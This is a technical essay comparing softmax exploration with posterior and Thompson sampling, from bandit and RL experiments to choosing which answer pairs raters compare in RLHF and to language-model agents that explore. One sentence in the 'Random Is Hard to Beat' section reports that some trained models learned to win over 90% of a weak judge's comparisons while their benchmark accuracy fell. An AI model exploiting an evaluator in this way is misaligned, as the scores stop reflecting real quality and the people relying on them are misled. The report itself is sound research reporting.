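In the 2014 paper with the 50-state chain, Osband and colleagues also tested softmax exploration on a more ordinary task, a simulated shop that recommends products to a series of customers.

### A shop with ten products

The shop has ten products and recommends five of them to each customer, one at a time. It earns 1 for each recommendation that the customer likes. The chance that she likes product a is

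P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_n γ_an x_n)),

where x_n is 1 if she has liked product n, −1 if she has disliked it and 0 if she hasn't seen it. The weight γ_an measures how well her reaction to n predicts her reaction to a. For example, someone who liked the first season of a television series will probably like the second. The weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If γ_an = 2 and the customer has seen only n, she has an 88% chance of liking a if she liked n, and a 12% chance if she didn't.

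There are 4,521 possible states before a recommendation and 28,510 combinations of a state and a product to recommend. With 1,200 customers, the shop makes only 6,000 recommendations, so an agent that learned about each combination separately could try at most 21% of them.

Both methods therefore used the same 110 features. Each product has one weight for its general appeal and ten for how reactions to other products change its value, and the agent learns a separate set of weights for each of the five steps. RLSVI drew new weights for each customer, while the other method fitted a single best estimate and chose products by softmax.

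Sharing features makes each observation more useful. When the shop recommends product a in fifth place, the customer's reaction changes a's estimated value in all 2,016 states where the shop could recommend it at that point. How much the shop learns depends on which weights the reaction helps estimate. One more reaction adds little if many earlier customers had seen product n before a, but if none had, it improves the estimate in 896 states. RLSVI's draws vary most where there is little data, so it tends to try such untested pairs, while softmax exploration tries them only by chance.

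Osband and colleagues ran softmax exploration at six fixed temperatures from 0.0001 to 10. The lowest is almost greedy. At the highest, a product worth one more success than another is only about 10% more likely to be chosen. They ran each method ten times on each of 100 random sets of weights. RLSVI's cumulative regret was clearly lower than that of softmax exploration over this wide range of temperatures, so a badly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain the result. They did not test a cooling schedule.

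### Looking one step ahead

The study also tested a bandit learner that used the same features and the same kind of random draws but predicted only the next reaction. It led at first because the next reaction is easier to learn than the total of all future reactions. RLSVI overtook it as data accumulated, and even outperformed a policy that knew every true weight but always recommended the product most likely to succeed next.

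At the first recommendation, a new customer has a 50% chance of liking any product, so these short-sighted rules, which score products only by her next reaction, rate them all equally. But some products reveal much more than others about what she will like later. The short-sighted learner also sampled from a posterior, so RLSVI's advantage over it comes from planning ahead.

RLSVI's distribution was itself a poor approximation to the true posterior. It set the noise variance of rewards to 0.001, although the variance of a yes/no reaction can be as high as 0.25. It also modelled values as weighted sums of the features, which is not exactly correct in this shop. RLSVI did well anyway, so some errors in a posterior are harmless, though others are harmful.

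### Neural networks on real data

*Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) notes that exact posterior sampling is often intractable when the posterior has no simple formula. This is the case for neural networks. Even for a linear model with d features, the usual exact method takes time proportional to d³, according to *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025).

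Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested many approximations on contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation before it chooses an arm. They built the problems from eight real datasets, including mushroom records, census data and songs, and ran each method 50 times. The table gives the average rank of the main methods at their default settings among about 50 versions, where a lower rank is better.

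| Method | Source of randomness | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | Draw from the posterior over all weights | 13.9 |
| Neural linear | Exact posterior over the last layer only | 22.0 |
| Bootstrapped networks | One of ten networks, picked at random | 22.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | Occasional random action | 23.6 |
| Parameter noise | Noise added to a trained network's weights | 27.4 |
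| Greedy network | None beyond training | 28.7 |
| Dropout | Randomly switched-off units | 30.5 |
| Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring | Noise added to training steps | 30.8 |
| Gaussian process | Posterior over functions, from 1,000 observations | 31.8 |
| Constant-rate gradient descent | Random batches of training data | 36.9 |
| Variational inference | Separate Gaussian for each weight | 39.8 |
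| Black-box α-divergence | As above, fitted to a different error measure | 46.6 |

Nine of these methods approximate a posterior with a neural network or a Gaussian process. Six of the nine ranked below the greedy network, and seven ranked below epsilon-greedy. Tuning helped; five of the nine beat both simple rules when each method used the best of its tested settings. These results show how fragile approximate posteriors can be, but the comparison did not include softmax exploration.

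One cause of the poor results was unfinished training. The networks usually trained on only 20 or 100 small batches after every 20 decisions, too few for some uncertainty estimates to converge. Riquelme and colleagues checked this with variational inference on a linear model, where they could also compute the fully trained answer. Stopping early caused a far larger loss than the approximation itself. Neural linear avoids the problem because it computes its last-layer posterior exactly, as the Bayesian deep Q-network does on Atari.

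Many of the real datasets also needed little exploration, and the randomness of training often provided enough. To test harder cases, the team designed the "wheel bandit", in which each context is a random point in a disc. One arm always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1, except near the rim, where one of the four, determined by the quadrant, gives 50. If the rim region starts at 95% of the radius, only about 10% of contexts fall in it, and an agent can easily settle on the safe arm. Neural linear did almost ten times better on the wheel bandit than the greedy networks, while bootstrapped networks did about as badly as the greedy ones.

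More recent methods replace the network's posterior with something easier to sample. *BFTS* (2026) uses Bayesian regression trees, and *PFN-TS* (2026) uses prior-data fitted networks, which are trained in advance on simulated data to make Bayesian predictions.

### When errors in the weights go together

A common shortcut is to ignore correlations between weights. Suppose an arm's value is the sum of two weights. Each weight has a variance of 1, but their correlation is −0.99 because the data determine the sum much more precisely than the individual weights. The sum's true standard deviation is 0.14. If the agent keeps the two variances and drops the correlation, it samples sums with a standard deviation of 1.41, ten times too large, and keeps exploring an arm whose value is already well estimated.

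Variational inference usually errs the other way. The best uncorrelated approximation by its measure gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.14. The sum of the weights then has a standard deviation of 0.20, which is about right. But when the arm's value depends on the difference between the weights, the agent samples with a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of the true 2.0.

Riquelme and colleagues tried both shortcuts on linear models. On the mushroom data, the exact posterior had 2.4% of the regret of random choice, the narrower approximation had 3.5%, and the one that dropped the correlations had 87%. With many weights, an agent that drops the correlations almost always acts on an implausible draw for at least one weight.

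### A small error that never shrinks

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that regret can grow linearly even if the approximation is always close to the exact posterior. They measured closeness with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, and the direction matters.

Suppose the approximation always moves 1% of the better arm's probability to the worse arm. The divergence of the exact posterior from the approximation never exceeds about 0.01, but the agent plays the worse arm in at least 1% of rounds forever. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, the agent loses at least 1,000 in expected reward over a million rounds. Softmax exploration at a fixed temperature has the same fault. Extra exploration can't fix it, because the agent already has all the data it needs.

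Variational inference minimises the divergence of the approximation from the exact posterior. Suppose the posterior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better than arm 1, and the approximation gives it 100%. The divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, and the agent plays only arm 2. If the results from arm 2 give no information about the difference between the arms, the posterior stays at 90%, the divergence stays at 0.105, and the agent never tries arm 1. Regret is linear in the 10% of cases where arm 1 is better.

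Occasional random choices fix this second fault. Phan and colleagues proved that regret becomes sub-linear if the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability that falls towards zero slowly enough, such as 1/t at round t. With 1/t, the agent makes only about 14 random choices in the first million rounds. These choices make the exact posterior converge on the best arm. The approximation must then converge on it too, because this divergence becomes very large if the approximation gives substantial weight to something the posterior has almost ruled out. The theorem does not give a rate at which regret shrinks relative to T.

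In simulations with 50 correlated arms and 3,000 rounds, including about 255 random trials reduced regret for both variational inference and an ensemble of five models. In a two-armed test, random trials helped when the approximate posterior was too narrow but not when it was too wide.

Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, gives a more favourable result for approximations that track the exact posterior accurately enough as data arrive. Such approximations keep the exact posterior's fast learning rate, apart from a term that depends on the approximation error. But the result concerns prediction, where the learner's choices don't affect which data it sees. A bandit algorithm uses the approximation to choose its actions, so a bad approximation also makes the data it collects less useful.

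Some theoretical results rely on a deliberately widened posterior. Mallick (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, studies a version of Thompson sampling that counts each observation as a fraction α of one. With d features and α proportional to 1/d, regret is at most of order d^1.5 · √T · log T. Mallick also proves that this choice of α can lead to regret of order d^1.5 · √T, so the widening used in the proof can itself increase regret. With 110 features and α = 1/110, the sampled values would vary about ten times as much as under the exact posterior. In the simulated shop, by contrast, RLSVI did well with a distribution that was much too narrow.

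### Single and joint predictions

Developers usually test a network on one prediction at a time. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can score perfectly on this test and still explore badly.

In their example, all but one of K arms are known to pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The correct prediction is therefore that every arm has a 50% chance of paying 1 on its next play. An agent with only these predictions can't tell which arm is worth testing, so it needs about K rounds on average to try the last one. With 1,000 arms, it loses about 500 in reward on average if that arm always pays 1. Softmax exploration does no better at any temperature, as with the informative action among distractors, while exact Thompson sampling needs only two rounds on average.

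Predicting two plays together shows the difference. An ordinary arm gives a reward of 1 twice in a row with probability 1/4, while the last arm does so with probability 1/2. The last arm also never gives a mixed result, which is common for an ordinary arm.

Joint predictions across arms also matter. Suppose 1,000 new arms either all give a reward of 1 or all give 0, and a familiar arm gives 0.5. One trial of any new arm reveals the reward of all of them. If the agent samples each arm's value independently, some untried arm nearly always gets a sampled value of 1. When the new arms all give 0, the agent therefore tries almost all 1,000 and loses about 500 in reward instead of 0.5. This happens even though its initial prediction for each arm was correct, because it treats the arms as unrelated.

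Joint information also matters to a learner that only makes single predictions, if it updates without storing old data. For example, the forecast of heads starts at 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one known to always land on the same, unknown side. After one head, the forecast should stay at 50% for the first coin and rise to 100% for the second. A learner that has stored only "50%" lacks the information to make the right update.

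Wen and colleagues also bound the Bayes regret of an approximate Thompson sampler whose joint predictions cover τ future results from every arm:

Regret(T) ≤ √(½ KT log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) · T,

where ε is the divergence between the correct joint predictions and the agent's. The first term is Russo and Van Roy's bound for exact sampling. With ten arms and a million rounds it is about 3,400, but an error of ε = 0.01 adds 141,000. Phan and colleagues' result suggests that some linear term is unavoidable, though it may be much smaller than this.

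### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a type of network designed for joint predictions. The network takes a random input z in addition to its ordinary input x. If changing z changes the output a lot, more data would probably help. The agent imitates posterior sampling by drawing one z per episode. Bootstrapped DQN is the special case in which z picks a head. The "epinet" is a design that needs less compute. It attaches a small network to an ordinary one and feeds z only to the small network.

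*The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that well-tuned methods differ clearly in the quality of their joint predictions but hardly at all in the quality of their single predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) then tested whether this affects decisions. Agents played 50,000 rounds of a bandit with 1,000 arms, each described by 100 numbers, with rewards generated by a random neural network. An agent's performance had a correlation of −0.01 with the quality of its single predictions and 0.73 with the quality of its joint predictions. The test compared only six kinds of agent, each run several times, so these correlations are less certain than the number of runs suggests.

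The epinet had the lowest regret, ahead of large ensembles that needed orders of magnitude more computation. Only the epinet and one type of ensemble consistently solved large deep-sea grids. Each member of that ensemble includes a fixed, untrained random network, which keeps the members' predictions different where they have no data. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights behaved much like a single network.

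### Confident and mistaken priors

Posterior sampling can also fail when the computation is exact but the prior is wrong. Suppose arm 2 is known to give a reward of 1 on 50% of pulls, and arm 1 does so on either 60% or 40%. The true rate for arm 1 is 60%, but the agent's prior gives that a probability of only 0.001. Thompson sampling therefore takes 1,000 rounds on average to try arm 1 for the first time, and by then it has lost about 100 in expected reward.

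After a success, the average wait for the next trial falls to 667 rounds, and after a failure it rises to 1,500. Weighted by their true probabilities of 60% and 40%, these still average 1,000. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove the general result that the average of 1 divided by the true model's posterior probability never changes. Typical runs recover because successes outnumber failures, but a few unlucky ones have much longer waits.

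For two arms and two possible models, Liu and Li show that worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when the prior gives the true model a small probability p. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% multiplies this regret by about ten. A good prior lowers regret, which is of order √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

These results do not conflict with the guarantees for Bayes regret. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that Thompson sampling's Bayes regret with K arms is at most 14√(KT) for any prior, provided the problem is drawn from that prior.

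Standard guarantees for fixed problems avoid this by assuming a diffuse prior, as *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out. A diffuse prior is harder to ensure when the prior is a model trained on past data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains that actions to which such a model gives a low probability of being best get little direct exploration. Its bound on regret per round has two parts. With K arms and T rounds, the part for ordinary learning is √(K log K / (2T)), which shrinks as the run gets longer. The part for the mistaken prior is √(KD/2), where D is the divergence of the true prior from the agent's, and it does not shrink with T. With ten arms, a million rounds and D = 0.001, the first part is 0.003 and the second is 0.07.

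Softmax exploration is less vulnerable to this mistake. Given the same prior, its estimates would be about 0.40 for arm 1 and 0.50 for arm 2, and at τ = 0.1 it would try arm 1 in about 27% of rounds. It would quickly collect evidence against the prior, but its fixed temperature would keep causing losses, as usual. A mistaken prior also does less harm when there are hundreds of arms and many are good. Liu and Li suggest that forcing Thompson sampling to explore more could make it less sensitive to the prior, but leave open whether it would still benefit as much from a good one.

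## Language models: choosing which answers people compare

Developers train language models on human judgements, which take time and money to collect. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Softmax exploration and posterior sampling are two ways of deciding which answers each rater compares.

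The reward model usually assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule, where r(y) is the score of answer y:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

An answer that scores 1 higher than another therefore wins 73% of comparisons. The formula is a softmax at τ = 1, but here it describes how raters choose between two answers, not how the agent chooses which answers to show them.

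### Four rules for choosing a pair

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four rules for choosing which answers to compare. In each round, the agent received 32 prompts and, for each one, chose two answers written by Google's small model Gemini Nano. A simulated rater picked one answer from each pair, and the agent updated its reward model. The rater was also a reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences.

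- Passive sampling, the standard practice, shows the rater two answers sampled from the language model.
- Softmax exploration scores 100 candidate answers with a single reward model, gives each a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), and draws two different ones.
- The maximum-information rule, infomax, uses an ensemble of reward models. For every pair among 100 candidates, each member predicts how likely the rater is to prefer the first answer. The agent picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.
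- Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and picks the candidate with that member's highest score, then does the same with a second draw. If both draws lead to the same answer, it repeats the second one up to 30 times, and after that picks the second answer uniformly at random.

Suppose a ten-member ensemble scores four candidate answers, A, B, C and D. A scores highest under six members and B under the other four, but their scores are close, so A's predicted chance of beating B is 60% under the six and 40% under the four. C and D score far below A and B under every member. C's predicted chance of beating D is 90% under half the members and 10% under the other half.

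Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, the only two answers that might be best. Infomax compares C with D, because the predictions for that pair have a variance of 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for A and B. The rater's choice would reveal only which of two poor answers is worse. Softmax exploration at a low temperature would also compare A with B, but only because both have high scores.

### Double Thompson sampling against a tuned softmax

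To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts and used the agent's reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers that answer to a single ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the win rate that passive sampling reached after 30,000. Softmax exploration was the best of the rules that used a point estimate. Double Thompson sampling beat it by a margin that the paper calls "dramatic" but shows only as plotted curves. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, as it would if it kept comparing poor answers.

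Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the softmax result. The team tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1,000 and found that low ones worked best, while very high ones did about as well as passive sampling. Picking the first answer greedily and the second by softmax did not improve performance. The best softmax agent was therefore close to greedy, and much of the variety in its answers came from the 100 candidates the language model generated for each prompt.

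Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the saving in queries grows with the amount of feedback and might reach several orders of magnitude after billions of interactions. They also observe that every rule's win rate appears to level off, and attribute this to the reward models' limited capacity. If passive sampling levels off at a lower win rate than double Thompson sampling, the number of queries it needs, relative to double Thompson sampling, will grow without limit as the target win rate approaches that lower level. That growth would not show that the saving keeps increasing with a larger reward model.

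### One prompt where softmax did not recover

The same study follows two answers to one prompt, one that the double Thompson sampling agent eventually picked and one that the softmax agent picked. The simulated rater prefers the double Thompson sampling agent's answer 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, that agent correctly predicted that its answer would win more often than not, while the softmax agent still predicted the opposite.

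The double Thompson sampling agent had also been wrong at times. But the upper end of its confidence interval, two standard deviations above its prediction, stayed above 50%, so it continued to treat the question as open. The softmax agent had no measure of uncertainty to make it revisit the question.

This resembles the lock-in of a two-armed bandit, but the mechanism is less direct. The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither agent could ask about it during training, and any correction had to come from comparisons of answers to other prompts. The difference is also small enough that it would take about 175 direct comparisons before a 57.5% preference typically stood two standard errors above an even split. One prompt on which the better rule happened to be right illustrates how recovery can work, but not how often softmax exploration fails to recover.

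### What else could explain the difference

Win rate measures the finished reward model rather than the answers shown during training, so this compares the rules by how many labels they need, not by their regret.

The raters are also simulated, and the same simulator labels the training pairs and judges the final answers, so an agent that learns the simulator's quirks scores higher for it. The simulator's choices matched real human choices on about 75% of held-out comparisons. It was deliberately noisy. Two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, the rate that would result if raters split roughly 74 to 26 on every pair.

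The softmax agent also used one reward network while the double Thompson sampling agent used ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration method. Ensembles can improve scores without improving exploration, as they did on Atari. A softmax agent that used the average score of the same ten networks would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't report one.

Other results make this explanation less likely. After training on 40,000 queries, the single network and the ensemble predicted individual preferences about equally well, and the ensemble was much better only at joint predictions, the kind that matter for exploration. Making the single network up to 16 times wider did not substantially improve it. Infomax also used an ensemble but still fell behind. However, picking the best of 100 answers depends on how accurate the highest scores are, which an average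 over all predictions may not show.

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier toy experiment with an artificial language of only two tokens. An agent that kept an ensemble of models and drew one member for each prompt to write both answers learned the preferred distribution of answers significantly faster than an agent with a single model. The agents again differed in both the number of models and the way of exploring, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

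### When random pairs do better

The pair of answers that most helps to identify the best answer may not be the most useful pair for training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models, used different rules to choose pairs and had another language model judge them. They then trained new models on each set of pairs, some as reward models and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a reward model.

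The table shows the gain in benchmark scores over the starting model. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |

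Double Thompson sampling did worse than choosing pairs at random on both measures. It found strong answers, but DPO learns little from comparing two strong answers. The label is close to random, and training makes the losing answer less likely even though it is also good.

Double reversed Thompson sampling, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, fixes this by picking the highest-scoring answer in one random draw and the lowest-scoring answer in another. The two answers usually differ in quality, and the random draws keep the choice varied. DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs were better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

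These results don't directly contradict the 2024 study. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to choose among the best of 100 answers from one language model, and comparisons between strong answers are useful training data for that task. Melikidze and colleagues trained new models for general benchmarks. Their study did not include softmax exploration, but a low-temperature softmax also tends to pair two high-scoring answers, so it would probably have the same problem with DPO.

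*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different selection rule, which picks the prompts on which the language model's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. In tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule improved win rates negligibly over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update. But answers can vary for reasons other than epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem has many good answers, and more data won't change that. The result is therefore weak evidence against posterior sampling.

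The same experiments show that win rate alone can be misleading. When a weak reward model acted as judge, some trained models learned to produce answers that it scored highly and won more than 90% of comparisons, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points.

### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

The 2024 study kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained both. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and a simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare four methods.

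- Offline training collects all the labels on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, using answers from the latest language model.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers and the rater compares two of them, chosen at random.
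- Information-directed exploration also works online, but picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of 100 members.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000 labels. This tenfold saving combines the gains from updating online and from choosing pairs by uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues plot all four methods but do not quantify the two gains separately. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter that reviewed the study, reports that periodic and plain online training helped but did not match information-directed exploration. Choosing pairs by uncertainty therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the saving.

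The comparison between the two online methods isolates the effect of pair choice better than the 2024 study did. Both methods train the language model on scores from a single point estimate, and the ensemble affects only which pair people see. The information-directed version used a larger final network for its point estimate, but the researchers report that the same change didn't help the other methods.

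The online gain also depended on a small change to training. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the basic update, an answer with a 70% chance of being preferred gets a training signal of +0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. A nudge of 0.01 changes them to +0.21 and −0.19. The nudge prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

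In one of their examples, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Under the pair rule, the least informative pair among 16 answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", which give the rater two different judgments to choose between.

The rule is nearly the same as the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Despite its name, it differs from Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, which weighs information against expected loss. Infomax may work better here because the language model improves during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor answers that would waste a comparison. Asghari and colleagues tested neither double Thompson sampling nor softmax exploration over reward scores, so their results don't show how either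 compares with the new method.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match one billion with offline training. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. Matching 20,000 labels to 200,000, and then one million to one billion, requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. The projection therefore depends on estimating two exponents accurately and on both curves keeping their shape. For offline training, it goes 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a 100% win rate, whereas the 2024 win rates appeared to level off.

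### Regret bounds for learning from preferences

In theoretical work on RLHF, the goal usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives answer a the probability

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model. This is a softmax with temperature β, weighted by the reference probabilities. In an ordinary bandit, choosing a worse arm at random always adds regret, but here the optimal policy itself is random.

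*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an agent can achieve regret of order log T by following the best policy for its current estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty. Greedy choice could not achieve this in an ordinary bandit with few arms. It works here partly because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula keeps every answer's probability at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so the agent never stops trying any answer that the reference model might give.

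However, the bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is about 485 million at β = 0.05 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02, a value used for the early chat model InstructGPT. The theorem shows how regret grows over a very long run, but it gives only a weak guarantee for a realistic number of labels.

Adding a bonus for uncertainty can also fail if the agent compares the wrong pair of answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where a₀ has a reward of 1 and a₁ and a₂ have rewards of 0. An optimistic method called VPO measures uncertainty relative to a₀. If it hasn't yet tried a₀, then based on its data both a₁ and a₂ might be much better than a₀, so it favours them. But it then compares them with each other and learns nothing about a₀.

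Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this method loses at least 1/2 per round for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds. Double Thompson sampling with the same prior for all three answers would at first include a₀ in about two thirds of its comparisons, because each answer is equally likely to score highest in a draw.

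The paper's own remedy is to compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. The regret of this method grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and the bound depends only polynomially on the number of answers and the range of rewards.

A typical comparison also reveals little about the size of a large reward difference. If one answer scores 10 higher than another, raters prefer the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* reports that the number of samples needed by all earlier online methods, passive or active, grew exponentially with the reward range, and introduces a method for which it grows only polynomially.

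*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) proves that posterior sampling has regret of order √T when raters compare whole sequences of actions. The constants depend on how complicated the possible value functions are. None of these results shows that posterior sampling needs fewer labels than a tuned softmax on a real language model.

Practical gains from the newer bonuses are modest so far. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a larger bonus for pairs of answers unlike those already compared. After three rounds of training, the model's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for DPO without a bonus. On general prompts, the win rates were 92.8% and 91.2%.

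### Agents that carry out posterior sampling in words

A language model can also be the agent that explores. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses three language models to carry out PSRL, which draws one model of the environment for each episode.

1. The first reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one plausible version of the environment.
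2. The second chooses actions that would be best if that version were true.
3. After the episode, the third revises the summary to account for what happened.

The first test used a five-armed bandit in which one arm succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 rounds, the agent had lower regret than exact Thompson sampling, but only with a suitable temperature. A language model picks each word by softmax, and at temperatures up to 1 its written hypotheses often favoured the arm with the most successes so far. At 1.2 they varied more, as true posterior draws would. The method therefore still required tuning a temperature, and 100 rounds are too few to show whether its regret would eventually become linear.

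In a second task, the agent had eight attempts to open a lock whose code had three different digits. After each digit, the agent learned whether it was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. The agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents, none of which used softmax exploration over value estimates.

There are 720 possible codes. If the first three digits guessed are all absent from the code, 210 codes remain, each with a 1 in 210 chance of being right. Posterior sampling always tries one of those 210. A softmax over each code's chance of being right would do so only 30% of the time at τ = 0.1, because at that temperature a value of 1/210 gets almost the same weight as a value of 0. At τ = 0.001 it would do so 98% of the time.

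The approach also had the lowest regret in a version of the word game Wordle, but it had limits in the other tasks. In a simulated customer service task, the agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem. When a language model wrote the prior, its list of possible solutions sometimes left out the true one, and the agent had no way to recover. The agent clearly beat the other designs only when the researchers made sure that the list included the true solution.

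In RiverSwim, a swimmer must repeatedly try to swim against a current to reach a large reward, but can always collect a tiny one downstream. On a river with only three positions, the agent's regret grew linearly when it used the language model GPT-4o, but was on par with ordinary PSRL when it used o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. On a longer river, even with o1-mini, the agent again made errors in working out the best actions for the plausible hypotheses it drew.
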